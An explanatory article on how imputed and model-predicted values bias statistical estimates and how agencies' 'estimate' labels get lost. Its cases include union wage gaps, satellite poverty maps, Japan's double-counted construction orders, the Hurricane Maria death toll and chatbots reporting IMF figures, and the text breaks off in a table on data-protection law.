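Many people in the Current Population Survey do not say what they earn. The Census Bureau fills these gaps with hot-deck imputation, which copies the earnings of a similar respondent. For weekly earnings, it matches people on age, race, sex, usual hours, occupation and education, but not on union membership. A union member who does not answer therefore usually gets a nonmember's earnings, and a few nonmembers get a union member's earnings. Both kinds of mismatch make the two groups' earnings look more alike.

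Simple algebra gives the size of the effect among workers who match on everything in the list. Nonmembers earn N on average and union members earn N + G, where G is the true gap. A share p belong to a union, and the bureau imputes a share r of earnings in each group. The average donor earns N + pG.

members' average in the file = (1 − r) × (N + G) + r × (N + pG)

nonmembers' average in the file = (1 − r) × N + r × (N + pG)

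gap in the file = (1 − r) × G

The imputed parts of average union and nonunion earnings are identical, so they cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The estimated gap shrinks by exactly the share of earnings that the bureau imputed, regardless of the share of workers in unions.

Suppose nonmembers earn $1,000 a week and union members earn $1,200, a true gap of 20%. One worker in ten belongs to a union, so the average worker earns $1,020. If the bureau imputes 30% of earnings in each group from donors chosen without regard to union status, average earnings in the file are $1,146 for members and $1,006 for nonmembers. The gap in the file is $140, or 14%.

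Match bias affects imputed microdata. *Match Bias in Wage Gap Estimates Due to Earnings Imputation* (Hirsch and Schumacher 2004) reported that about 30% of workers in the survey had imputed earnings and that recent estimates of the union wage gap were 5 percentage points too low. *Reconsidering Union Wage Effects* (Hirsch 2003) estimated the private-sector gap for 2001 at about 14% before correcting for this bias and about 20% after. Labor economists had broadly agreed on 15%, partly because of estimates with this bias.

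Match bias also distorts trends. The share of people who don't answer the earnings questions rose from 12–15% in the 1980s to as much as 25% in the 2000s and 2010s, according to *The Good, The Bad and The Ugly* (Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak, 2025). Over that time, a constant union wage gap of 20% would have appeared to fall from about 17% to 15%.

*A Comparison of Annual Earnings Data in the Current Population Survey* (Purcell, 2024) gives the latest figures for annual earnings, which the survey asks about every March. The Census Bureau imputed wages for 21.9% of workers in March 2022, and the share had been between 21% and 23% for several years. If the imputation did not match workers on union status, a 20% union wage gap would appear as 15.6% in an analysis of those data.

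Purcell also compared the survey with employers' reports to the Social Security Administration. The table shows how far the survey amounts were from the employers' figures in March 2021.

| Survey amount | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the household | −15.5% | −0.8% | +17.5% |
| Imputed | −40.1% | +5.2% | +87.5% |

Half of the imputed amounts were more than 40% too low or more than 87% too high. Errors this large can still average out in a national figure, but an imputed wage is a poor guide to what a particular worker earns.

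The usual remedy is to drop workers with imputed earnings, which is possible because the microdata flag them. Unionstats' long-running estimates, *Union Wages, Nonunion Wages, and Union Wage Gaps*, leave these workers out of every year except 1994 and 1995, when researchers can't identify them and adjust the result instead. *Union Membership, Coverage, Density, and Employment* (Hirsch, Macpherson and Even, 2025) puts the private-sector union wage premium for 2024 at 14.6% after allowing for differences between workers and jobs. Including the 30% of earnings that were imputed would have lowered that estimate to about 10%.

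Dropping people who refuse to answer works only if they resemble the people who answer. Purcell cites work by Bollinger and others that found the lowest and highest earners were the most likely to leave the question blank.

Adding union status to the match list would remove this bias, but the list already creates several thousand cells, and splitting each by union membership would leave many without a union donor. Bias would also remain for any other characteristic not on the list. Hirsch and Schumacher found it in the wage gaps between industries and between public and private employers.

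Measured values contain errors too. Hirsch assumed that 2% of workers are wrongly recorded as union members or nonmembers. If 9% of private-sector workers truly belong to a union, about one in six recorded members is then a nonmember. Correcting for this raised the 2001 gap further, to about 27%. This correction is less certain than the one for imputation, because nobody knows the true rate of misrecording.

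### Several imputations instead of one

Imputation also makes results look too precise. If 300 of 1,000 workers have imputed earnings, software calculates the standard error as if all 1,000 had answered. Only 700 did, so the true standard error of the average is at least 20% larger.

Multiple imputation deals with this by filling each gap several times, with a different plausible value each time. The analyst runs the same analysis on every completed file and combines the results with a rule that the statistician Donald Rubin devised:

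total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here m is the number of completed files, W is the average sampling variance within a file, and B is the variance of the estimates between files, which measures how much the estimate depends on the imputed values.

Suppose an agency includes union status in its imputation model and releases five files. The estimated union wage gaps are 18%, 19%, 21%, 21% and 21%, each with a standard error of 2 points. The combined estimate is their average, 20%. W is 4, the square of the standard error, and B, the variance of the five estimates, is 2. The total variance is 4 + 1.2 × 2 = 6.4, so the standard error rises from 2.0 to about 2.5 points. Someone who used only one file would report a margin of error of about 4 points when it should be about 5.

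The 1/m term accounts for using only five files. Twenty files would lower the standard error only to 2.47, so a few are usually enough.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used multiple imputation for income in its Consumer Expenditure Survey since 2004. An analyst who replaces each missing income with the average of its imputed values loses the differences among those values, which reflect uncertainty about the missing income.

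*SHARELIFE Imputations* (2026) describes the method used to impute missing wages and self-employment income in a European survey of older people. It plots each imputed version against the reported amounts. It also reports very similar results from a method that gives extra weight to respondents who resemble those who didn't answer. This similarity is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the imputed amounts are accurate, because both methods assume that people with the same recorded characteristics have similar incomes whether or not they answer.

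Rubin's rule can't correct the bias that arises when an imputation model omits the variable under study. If the agency leaves out union status, all five files show a gap of about 14%, and the rule puts a suitably wide margin of error around that incorrect estimate.

### Accurate predictions, wrong regressions

Match bias is a simple case of a problem that also affects machine learning. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* demonstrates it with simulated data in which an outcome depends equally on ten unrelated factors, plus random noise. The researchers trained four models on different sets of factors. They then used each model's predictions in place of the true outcome to estimate the effect of factor 1. The true effect was 1. The middle column shows the most that a perfect model with those factors could explain, calculated from the set-up.

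| Factors the model used | Variation it could explain at most | Estimated effect of factor 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 91% | About right |
| 1 and 2 | 18% | About right |
| 2 to 10 | 82% | Near zero |
| 2 and 3 | 18% | Near zero |

The model in the third row predicts the outcome far better than the one in the second, yet its predictions make factor 1 look irrelevant. Factor 1 wasn't one of the model's inputs, so the predictions can't vary with it. Real factors are usually related to one another, so leaving one out is more likely to distort its estimated effect than to remove it. Even the models that gave about the right effect made it look too certain, because predictions lie closer to the regression line than real outcomes do.

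A test on real records from Florida's voter register shows the same weakness. The register contains each voter's own statement of their race, so the researchers could compare it with the race that a voter's surname suggested. They calculated turnout in the 2008 election both ways:

| Group | Accuracy of predicted race | True turnout | Turnout using predicted race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
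| Black | 88% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Hispanic | 94% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| Asian | 99% | 61.0% | 60.7% |
| Other | 96% | 63.8% | 62.1% |

The largest error is for the "other" group, despite an accuracy of 96%. The group is small, so a model that never assigned anyone to it would also have high accuracy. Errors in two groups can also combine when the groups are compared. The true turnout gap between white and Hispanic voters is 12.1 points, but the estimate using predicted race is 10.6.

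Even a simple formula can produce a prediction. Body mass index, calculated from weight and height, is a common stand-in for body fat. The same paper compared it with body scans from the US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. Some of the associations between obesity and age, sex and race differed in size or even direction, depending on which measure defined obesity. The survey suspended the scans during the pandemic, so nobody can repeat the check on its later rounds.

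What matters for a regression is whether the model's errors are related to the factor under study. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, write this for an outcome that a model predicted:

estimated effect = true effect + Cov(error, X) ÷ Var(X)

X is the factor and Cov is the covariance, which is zero if the errors have no linear relationship with X. The formula leaves out ordinary confounding, which would bias the result even with perfect data. Suppose forest covers 40% of the land both near roads and far from them. If a satellite model estimates 37% near roads and 43% far away, its average is right, but a researcher would conclude that roads reduce forest cover by 6 percentage points.

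Sanford and colleagues produced this kind of error in a simulation with satellite images of West Africa. They made the images greener on steep land, where satellites tend to overestimate forest, and placed roads mostly on gentle slopes. Roads had no effect on forest in the simulation, but the predictions made it appear that they did.

### Shrinkage in satellite poverty maps

Models that predict poverty from satellite images err in a more regular way, overestimating the wealth of poor places and underestimating that of rich ones. This happens because researchers train them to keep the expected error small. If an image looks like a place with a wealth score of 80, but the training data contain one such place and thousands with scores near 70, a prediction slightly below 80 has a smaller expected error than a prediction of 80.

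Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, worked out what this does to estimates of whether aid helps. If the predictions follow a straight line,

prediction = k × true value + m + random error

then k is less than 1 when the model shrinks differences. Comparing places that randomly received aid with places that did not removes the constant m, and the random errors average out. Every estimated effect is then k times the true effect.

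The researchers trained a neural network on wealth scores from about 69,000 survey clusters in 30 African countries, each covering 20 to 30 households. The model explained about 75% of the variation in wealth in places outside its training data, which is good for this kind of work. Its k was 0.79, so by their formula, a program that raised wealth by 5 points would appear to raise it by just under 4.

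They then compared ways to undo the shrinkage in a simulation with known true effects. A slope of 1 means that estimated effects rise one for one with true effects.

| Method | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Training the model to avoid errors at the extremes | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with 10% fresh survey data | 0.985 | 0.19 |
| Linear correction | 1.008 | 0.05 |
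| Tweedie's correction | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The linear correction subtracts m from each prediction and divides the result by k. Both values are estimated from surveyed places that were not in the model's training data. Tweedie's correction also uses the distribution of the predictions to adjust each one. Neither correction requires the researcher evaluating the aid program to collect new survey data.

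Shrinkage did much less damage with real aid projects from the World Bank and China than in the simulation, so correcting for it helped less. The team estimated the projects' effects from survey data and again from predictions. Without a correction, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.958, and the average difference was 0.69 points on the 100-point wealth scale. With Tweedie's correction, the correlation rose to 0.998 and the average difference fell to 0.57 points.

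The corrections also assume that aid doesn't change the model's errors, which is doubtful for some programs. Satellite images can show a new road but not money in a savings account. If a cash grant raises wealth in ways that no image shows, the predictions may not change at all, and dividing an estimated effect of zero by 0.79 would still give zero.

Small-area estimates shrink differences in much the same way. In the earlier small-county example, the published poverty rate gave the survey a weight of 0.2 and a regression a weight of 0.8. Suppose a local jobs program cut the true rate by 5 points. If the tax and benefit records behind the regression did not reflect the change, the published rate would fall by only 1 point on average, so an evaluation based on it would make the program look much less effective than it was.

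### When one model supplies another

Researchers can also find patterns in modelled data that come from the agency's model. The Census Bureau predicts county poverty partly from the number of people receiving food assistance. A researcher who uses the published rates to study how food assistance relates to poverty would find a relationship that comes partly from the bureau's own equation.

The relationship would also look more exact than it is. In the small-county example, true poverty rates typically differ from the regression's predictions by about 3 points. The published rates include only a fifth of the gap between survey and prediction, so they typically differ from the predictions by about 1.3 points. The researcher would therefore not see most of the scatter that points to other causes.

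The modelled population estimates for Papua New Guinea have the same problem, because the statisticians who produced them used roads, among other things, to predict the number of buildings. Someone who found in these estimates that people cluster around roads would need to know how much of that pattern came from the headcounts and how much from the model.

Checking a new model against a modelled series is circular as well. A satellite model trained on the published county poverty rates could score well by reproducing the bureau's regression, including its mistakes in unusual counties. An independent test has to compare the new model's predictions with measured values, such as the survey results for large counties where those are reliable.

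A researcher can avoid the most obvious mistake by checking which variables the agency used to produce the estimates. The Census Bureau lists all five variables in its county poverty model. Such a list is of little use for a neural network that reads satellite images, because the network can pick up roads, roofs and fields without anyone having named them as variables.

### Correcting with a validation sample

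The most general remedy is prediction-powered inference, which extends the difference estimator from averages to regressions and other analyses. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, use a version that takes three steps:

1. Run the regression on the large file of predictions.
2. Run it on the validation sample, using the trusted values.
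3. Run it on the validation sample again, using the predictions.

corrected estimate = result 1 + (result 2 − result 3)

Suppose the predictions in the large file give an effect of 1.40. In the validation sample, the trusted values give 1.05 and the predictions give 1.45, so the predictions overstate the effect by 0.40. Subtracting this difference from 1.40 gives a corrected estimate of 1.00. The difference is fairly precise even in a small sample, because both validation estimates use the same records and chance affects them in similar ways.

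Kluger and colleagues tested this on data about US house prices, income, roads and night-time lights. They treated 1,500 of 40,000 records as fully measured and used satellite predictions of lights and roads for the rest, then repeated the exercise 10,000 times. Treating the predictions as data consistently overestimated the effect of night-time lights. Estimates from the 1,500 measured records alone were right on average but so noisy that they were sometimes less accurate than the biased ones. The corrected estimates were right on average and less noisy. In their experiments, treating predictions as data sometimes produced errors of a third or more.

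In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) set out three conditions for the basic method. The validation records must come from the same population as the rest, the model must have been trained on other data, and the file must contain the model's other inputs for every record. They tested two of these conditions on similar house price data. When they reused the training records for validation, the margins of error were too narrow. When the chance of having a measured price depended on the price itself, every method failed, including the one that ignored predictions.

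Poor predictions can also add noise. A formula in Song and colleagues implies that, with a small validation sample, the basic method improves the estimate of an average only if a $1 difference in the predictions goes with a difference of more than 50 cents in the true values. Refined versions avoid this by giving weak predictions less weight.

Design-based correction relaxes the requirement that validation cases be a simple random sample. An agency may want its experts to recheck more codes in some occupations than in others. The analyst then divides each error by the record's chance of a recheck:

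corrected value = prediction + (trusted value − prediction) ÷ chance of a recheck

Unchecked records keep their predicted values. Suppose the software wrongly codes ten people as nurses, and experts recheck one in ten records coded as nurses. The nine unchecked records count as 1 each, and the rechecked one counts as 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.1 = −9, so the ten add up to the correct total of zero. The value for a single record makes no sense, but averages and regressions come out right.

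This method works only if the analyst knows each place's chance of being surveyed. Pettersson and colleagues could not use it for their poverty maps because inclusion in the household surveys depended partly on undocumented aid decisions.

### Splitting the data

Sometimes no trusted values exist, as with the emotional tone of a speech. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) proposes a method for such cases when the predicted variable is the possible cause rather than the outcome. Random error in such a variable usually makes its effect look too small.

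The researcher splits the underlying material at random, such as the words of each speech, and produces a separate prediction from each half. Both contain the true value, but their errors are independent. In a regression the researcher can then use one prediction as an instrument for the other, which in the simplest case means:

effect = Cov(outcome, second prediction) ÷ Cov(first prediction, second prediction)

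Suppose the true effect is 2, the true values have a variance of 1 and the errors in each prediction have a variance of 0.5. An ordinary regression on one prediction gives 2 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33. The formula above gives 2 ÷ 1 = 2, because the independent errors drop out of both covariances.

Canen and Enamorado reanalysed a study of more than half a million speeches in the German parliament. The original study had found that speeches closer to the topics women typically raise drew fewer reactions. After the correction, the effect was 50% to 100% larger for most outcomes. A second reanalysis, of Chinese firms' response to an anti-poverty campaign, also gave a larger effect. The true effect is unknown in both cases, so the support for the method comes from simulations, where uncorrected effects were sometimes about half the true size and corrected ones were very close to it.

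The method's weak point is its assumption that errors in the two halves of a speech are independent. A language model that misses sarcasm will miss it in both halves, so splitting removes the random part of the error but leaves the shared part. This is a serious limit for official data, because coding software tends to repeat its mistakes.

### What agencies would have to release

| Remedy | What the analyst needs from the agency |
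|---|---|
| Dropping imputed values | A flag on every imputed value |
| Multiple imputation | Several completed files, and a list of variables in the imputation model |
| Linear correction for shrinkage | The values of k and m from data the model did not train on |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random validation sample with both the prediction and the trusted value |
| Design-based correction | The same, plus each record's chance of selection |
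| Split samples | Two predictions made from independent halves of the material |

Flags are enough for US earnings because most workers report what they earn, so an analyst can drop the flagged estimates and still have a usable sample. Flags help much less with machine coding. In the American Community Survey, a language model assigns most occupation codes without a clerk. If a researcher used flags to drop those codes, the remaining answers would be the ones hardest for the model to code, such as vague or unusual job descriptions, and would not represent the workforce. These clerk-coded cases can't serve as a validation sample either, because they provide no information about the model's errors on easier cases.

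With a few thousand records coded by both the model and an expert, researchers could correct for the model's errors on any question, as long as the records included enough of the relevant workers. The Census Bureau must already have some records like this, because it has estimated the model's error rate.

The sample does not need to be large to be useful. In the forest example, suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and half of the checked locations are near roads. A researcher could then estimate the false effect of roads to within about 3 points with 400 checked locations, or about 1.5 points with 1,600.

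Small groups are harder because a random sample of 2,000 records would include about two people from an occupation that employs one worker in a thousand. An agency would have to oversample that occupation and publish the selection probabilities. It would also need a new sample whenever it changed its model or the error rates drifted.

Privacy is another obstacle. Expert codes come with job descriptions that might identify someone, and the best check on survey earnings uses people's tax records. Bollinger and colleagues linked the Current Population Survey to Social Security earnings records for 1996 to 2019, but other researchers must apply to use those files. An agency could run the three regressions itself on request and release only the corrected result, or publish error rates for broad groups.

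Even the trusted values may be wrong. When Bollinger and colleagues treated Social Security records as the truth, people with low earnings seemed to overstate them in the survey and people with high earnings to understate them. When they allowed for mistakes in the records, such as missing cash pay or a link to the wrong person, most of that pattern disappeared and the survey errors looked more like random noise. If a worker correctly reported cash wages in the survey that were missing from the records, a correction based on the records would treat those wages as a survey error.

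## How labels get lost on the way to the reader

Researchers can correct for modelled values only if they know which values are modelled. Most other readers never see the agency's database. They find a figure in a colleague's spreadsheet, a chart, a news story or a chatbot's answer, and the flag marking it as modelled can be lost each time someone copies the figure.

### From the database to the headline

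A table might show the number of unemployed people in four regions, in thousands, with two figures from an agency's survey and two from its model.

| Region | Unemployed | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | A (normal) |
| South | 100 | A (normal) |
| East | 60 | E (estimated) |
| West | 40 | E (estimated) |

The flags are in a separate column, so a user who exports only the numbers loses them. Software that follows SDMX's default can then treat the two estimates as normal values.

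Adding up the column removes the flags even if the export kept them. The total is 300, and a single-letter flag can't show that a third of it is modelled.

The problem is worse for growth rates, because a small error in a level becomes a large error in a change. Suppose last year's survey found 39,000 unemployed people in the West, and this year's estimate of 40,000 could be 2,000 too high or too low. The reported rise is 2.6%, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 2.6% to a rise of 7.7%. If someone calculates the 2.6% in a spreadsheet, the result has no flag to show that it is based on an estimate.

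A chart shows which points are estimates only if the person drawing it marks them, for example with a dashed line. Plotting programs draw every point alike by default, and some also join the points on either side of a gap. In a chart of the US rent index, a straight line from September to November 2025 fills in the missing October value by interpolation, a method the Bureau of Labor Statistics had decided against.

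A press release has room for a few numbers, and press officers usually put the method in the notes at the end. Headlines have room for only one number, and those about the FBI's 2021 murder figures left out the significance test. A chatbot can leave out even more, since it may take its figure from a news story and repeat it in a single sentence.

### Late returns in Japan's construction orders

An agency can also lose the label before it publishes anything. Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) surveys building firms every month about the orders they have received. The firms send paper forms through their prefectural governments, and some send several months' forms at once.

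From the start of Japan's construction orders survey in April 2000, the land ministry (MLIT) told prefectural staff to add figures from late forms to the current month's. Staff erased the firm's pencilled total and wrote in the combined sum. MLIT's *建設工事受注動態統計調査の不適切処理に係る検証委員会報告書の概要* (2022), a summary of an independent inquiry, reports an official's explanation that reopening earlier months was impractical and that discarding the late forms would have made the annual total too low.

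In April 2013 the ministry began to impute the orders of firms that had not replied, by multiplying the reported orders by the inverse of the response rate, but it kept adding in the late forms. Suppose ten firms each receive 100 million yen of orders a month. Two miss the April deadline and send their April forms with their May ones.

| Treatment (million yen) | April | May | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
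| True orders | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Late forms added to May, no imputation | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Imputation, late forms left out | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Imputation and late forms added to May | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,200 |

Either rule alone gives the right total, but applying both counts the two firms' April orders twice, once as an estimate and once as a late return.

The inquiry found that the clerks who processed the forms did not connect their routine with the new formula, and the staff who designed the formula did not have the routine in mind. Nobody had the job of checking how a change in one step would affect the final figure. The inquiry found no sign that anyone had deliberately inflated the orders.

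The statistics office's head had learned of the double counting by November 2019. The ministry then told the prefectures to stop rewriting forms. But its own staff kept adding the previous month's late orders, covering the original entries with masking tape, because a sudden stop would have made the series jump. They stopped only with the figures for April 2021. When the ministry published improved results that June, it did not mention the double counting.

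The Asahi newspaper reported the rewriting on December 15, 2021, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida acknowledged it in parliament the same day. Kajimoto and Komiya report in *Japan overstated some construction order data for years, PM says* that the ministry said the Board of Audit, which examines government accounts, had raised the matter earlier. An official told them the office had been "under pressure not to reduce samples".

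MLIT published the corrections in August 2022 in *建設工事受注動態統計調査の不適切処理に係る遡及改定について*. The table shows how much the old figures for total orders exceeded the new ones in selected fiscal years, which start in April.

| Fiscal year | Overstatement, trillion yen | Overstatement, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 2015 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 2018 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| 2019 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The error distorted growth as well as the level. The overstatement shrank by 1.9 trillion yen between 2018 and 2019, so the published figures understated growth by the same amount.

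A second mistake partly offset the first. The ministry had included the 50 largest builders, which nearly always reply, when it calculated the response rate for the other firms. This made the rate too high and the multiplier too low. An expert panel reran the old method on data for fiscal 2020 and found that double counting alone raised total orders by 7.7%, while the wrong response rate lowered them by 0.9%.

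The panel could not recover the original entries because staff had erased them. Its report, MLIT's *「建設工事受注動態統計調査の不適切処理に係る遡及改定に関する検討会議」の報告書について* (2022), recommends splitting each combined total evenly over the months it covered. The panel tested this method on April to December 2020, when it knew the true monthly amounts, and the nine-month total was off by 0.25%. That is a good result, but applying it to earlier years assumes that firms replied late in much the same way then. The corrected figures for April 2013 to November 2019 are therefore partly modelled themselves and need their own flag.

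The double counting had little effect on gross domestic product. The ministry's broader measure of construction activity multiplies reported work by the ratio of actual construction investment to total orders. The double counting inflated both the work and the orders, so it mostly cancelled out, leaving an error of 0.2% to 0.6%. The survey's next large error, caused by one firm misreporting its orders, did not cancel out, and correcting it in June 2024 forced a revision of GDP, according to MLIT's *建設工事受注動態統計調査の誤報告対策に関する中間整理* (2024).

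The inquiry criticised the ministry for adding late returns without publishing a note. One sentence stating that monthly totals included late orders from earlier months would have given outside economists a chance to notice the conflict with the new imputation. The ministry has since deleted its old press releases for the corrected months, so a reader who finds an old total in a news article can no longer trace it to its original release.

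### The death toll of Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, and the official death toll stood at 64 for almost a year. That figure was an incomplete count. Doctors had no clear guidelines for certifying deaths in a disaster, so many death certificates did not mention the storm.

Puerto Rico's government commissioned a study from George Washington University. Its researchers used deaths from earlier years to estimate how many people would have died between September 2017 and February 2018 without Hurricane Maria, then subtracted that estimate from the number who did die. They got 2,975 excess deaths, with a 95% interval of 2,658 to 3,290.

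The estimate of excess deaths depends on the population as well as the number of deaths, because many people left the island. Suppose a model predicted 14,000 deaths and 16,000 people died, an excess of 2,000. If 5% of residents had left, the prediction should be 13,300, and the excess rises to 2,700. The interval covers random variation in deaths, but not error in the figure for how many people left.

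Three studies covered the period up to December 2017 and disagreed widely:

| Study | Method | Excess deaths to December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey, May 2018 | Researchers asked nearly 3,300 households about deaths | 4,645 |
| George Washington University, August 2018 | Model of expected deaths | 2,098 |
| Analysis of monthly deaths, August 2018 | Comparison with earlier years | 1,139 |

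Science News' *Officials raise Puerto Rico’s death toll from Hurricane Maria to nearly 3,000* called the rival figures "counts", although all are estimates. The household survey's 95% interval ran from 793 to 8,498.

Governor Ricardo Rosselló ordered that 2,975 become Puerto Rico's official death toll from Hurricane Maria. "Although this is an estimate, it has a scientific basis," he said in *Hurricane Maria death toll raised to 2,975 in Puerto Rico*, published by the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. The story still opens by stating that the hurricane killed 2,975 people. Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018) kept the word "estimated" in its text, but its headline called the figure a "death count." CBS News' *Hurricane Maria caused an estimated 2,975 deaths in Puerto Rico* quotes a speaker who left out the label: "it's 2,975 people who suffered."

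Axios and CBS News also compared the toll with the 1,833 deaths from Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Maria's toll is higher even at the bottom of its interval, but the two figures measure different things. The 1,833 is a tally of deaths attributed to Katrina, and the nearest equivalent for Maria is the count of 64, which was inadequate.

Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025) set out to re-estimate excess deaths for the same six months in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, but the older number remains in use. In July 2026, Coto (2026) wrote for the Associated Press, in *Federal audit finds Puerto Rico awaiting billions of dollars nearly a decade*, that an "estimated 2,975 people died". The sentence kept the word "estimated" after eight years but gave no range, and a figure exact to the last person suggests a precision the study never had.

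Losing the label did less harm here than the old toll of 64 had done, because 2,975 is almost certainly much closer to the truth. "About 3,000" would have been better still, because a rounded number looks approximate even to someone who has never heard of the study, and it still does after being copied.

### Figures from a chatbot

A language model can answer a question about the economy without consulting any database, by writing a number that resembles those in its training text. Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested how often the number is right. They asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026) reports the results:

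| How the staff asked | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

The percentages must refer to individual growth rates, because 34% of ten tables is not a whole number. Each table had 56 rates, so even the smallest test covered 280 rates. The staff published the results in March 2026. Newer models that can search databases and run code would probably do better.

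Wrong figures from a chatbot can be hard to spot. The IMF's slide deck *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (2025) shows a chatbot giving a debt figure of 117.1. The IMF's own database had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, so the chatbot's figure was plausible but matched neither. The slides predict that users will ignore the standard disclaimer about AI errors because the results look reasonable.

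The IMF's remedy is to stop the model from writing numbers. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model turns the user's question into a structured query, sends it to the statistical agency's database, and passes back what the database returns, so the user gets the exact published figure.

A chatbot can report a figure exactly but omit its label. The IMF's growth rates for 2025 were estimates or forecasts when its staff ran the test, and a chatbot could have scored full marks by listing them beside the final rates for 2018 without distinguishing the two. SDMX's standard query interface has had a "dataonly" option, which returns the numbers without attributes such as their status. A query system therefore keeps the label only if its designers have it request the status and tell the model to include it in the answer.

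The Australian Bureau of Statistics has compared two ways of connecting a language model to its tables. One turns the tables into short text summaries, which the model searches. The other stores them as a network of linked variables and places, which the model queries. The network was more accurate for looking up or ranking figures, while the summaries covered more of the questions that compared or described regions. Whether labels reach the reader depends on how the tables are converted as much as on how they are searched. If a summary leaves out the asterisk that warns of a large standard error, the model can't pass the warning on.

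The same newsletter, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Methodological News, June Quarter 2026* (2026), describes a framework for testing AI systems before release. A subject expert designs scenarios, and a language model uses them to write questions with correct answers. The system under test answers the questions, and another model scores the replies. The metrics include accuracy, relevance, clarity and tone, but not whether the reply gives a figure's status, such as "estimate". If the correct answer is recorded as "19.2%", a reply of "19.2%" can score perfectly even if the agency flagged the rate as an estimate. The bureau could fix this with little effort by including the status in the correct answers.

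Research on retracted articles comes close to testing whether chatbots tell readers about a source's status. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) cites a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. The OECD suggests that discontinued or replaced statistical series could keep circulating in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because journals often post retraction notices separately from the articles, while a statistical agency can send a flag in the same record as the value.

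An agency could easily test whether a system passes on these labels by asking it for 200 figures flagged as estimated or provisional and 200 normal ones, then counting how often the replies mention each figure's status. If the system passed on 60% of the flags, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. The normal figures would show whether it calls everything an estimate.

### Keeping the label attached

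The World Bank puts the marker in the series name, as in "modeled ILO estimate". This takes almost no work for a new series, but renaming an old one can break formulas and programs that look it up by name. The marker also disappears if somebody shortens the name, and software may now do this. The World Bank's *DECDG AI for Data* describes a program that uses AI to rewrite indicator names and definitions for clarity. The program would need a rule protecting words like "modeled".

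An agency can instead put the flag and the value in one field, so that the East's unemployment appears as "60e". The flag then stays with the value in any export, but most spreadsheets treat "60e" as text and leave it out of sums. In the four-region table, the total would be 200 instead of 300, with no error message. A total that is a third too low is a bigger problem than a missing flag, so this format suits only tables that people read and never calculate with.

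Machine-readable metadata, which describes the data in a form software can process, avoids that problem by keeping the value and its status in separate but linked fields. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025), which provides guidance for the department, including the Census Bureau, recommends documentation that both people and machines can read, according to ExecutiveGov. Its aims include making AI answers more accurate and giving official data more weight than less reliable sources, FedScoop reported. Staff have to write the descriptions and update them with every change of method, and the benefit depends on other people's software reading them.

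The department also lists digital signatures as future work. A signature lets software check that nobody has altered a file since the agency released it. If the agency signed each value together with its status, a program could detect a missing flag, but only if it were built to check.

The strictest remedy is to program the agency's database never to return a value without its status. That would stop the loss at the first export, though a user could still delete the flag afterwards. It would also break existing programs written to receive only a number. Many old series have no recorded status, and staff under pressure to fill thousands of empty fields might mark everything "normal". They could use SDMX's code for an unknown status instead. Some users would turn to unofficial copies, which may have no flags.

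A reasonable compromise is to include each figure's status by default in responses for new releases, mark the status of older figures as unknown, and return bare numbers only on explicit request. The response could also include a short, quotable description, such as "19.2%, a modelled estimate with a typical error of 2.7 points". Journalists and chatbots could then copy the warning as easily as the number. Each description would need checking, but an agency could generate most of them from fields it already stores.

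None of this would have helped with the Japanese orders, because the ministry's database never held the information. The forms needed a second box for late orders, so staff could record them without erasing anything.

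## Inferred facts about people in government records

Benefit offices, border forces and public health insurers keep records on individuals. Some entries in those records are inferred values, which come from a model or rule rather than a measurement. Statisticians can tolerate errors in single records if they roughly cancel out in the total, but an official deciding one person's case uses only that person's record, so an error in it can affect the decision.

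Suppose a model estimates the weekly income of 10,000 people. It is right on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of $150. The estimated average for the whole group will typically be off by only about $1.50, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out. But if an office uses the estimates to stop paying a benefit at $600 a week, about a quarter of the people who earn $500 will have estimates above that limit.

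When US statistical agencies collect answers for statistics under a promise of confidentiality, the law forbids them to use those answers in decisions about the respondent. A person therefore doesn't lose food assistance because hot-deck imputation filled in their missing wages with another respondent's. Most other government records have no such protection.

### Duties to mark a guess as a guess

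None of the three laws below has a separate rule for labelling what a model produces, but their general duties cover it.

| Law | Who must follow it | Duty | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Most organisations in the EU; the UK has its own version | Keep personal data accurate for its purpose, and correct or erase errors without delay | Demand a correction, or add a statement to an incomplete record |
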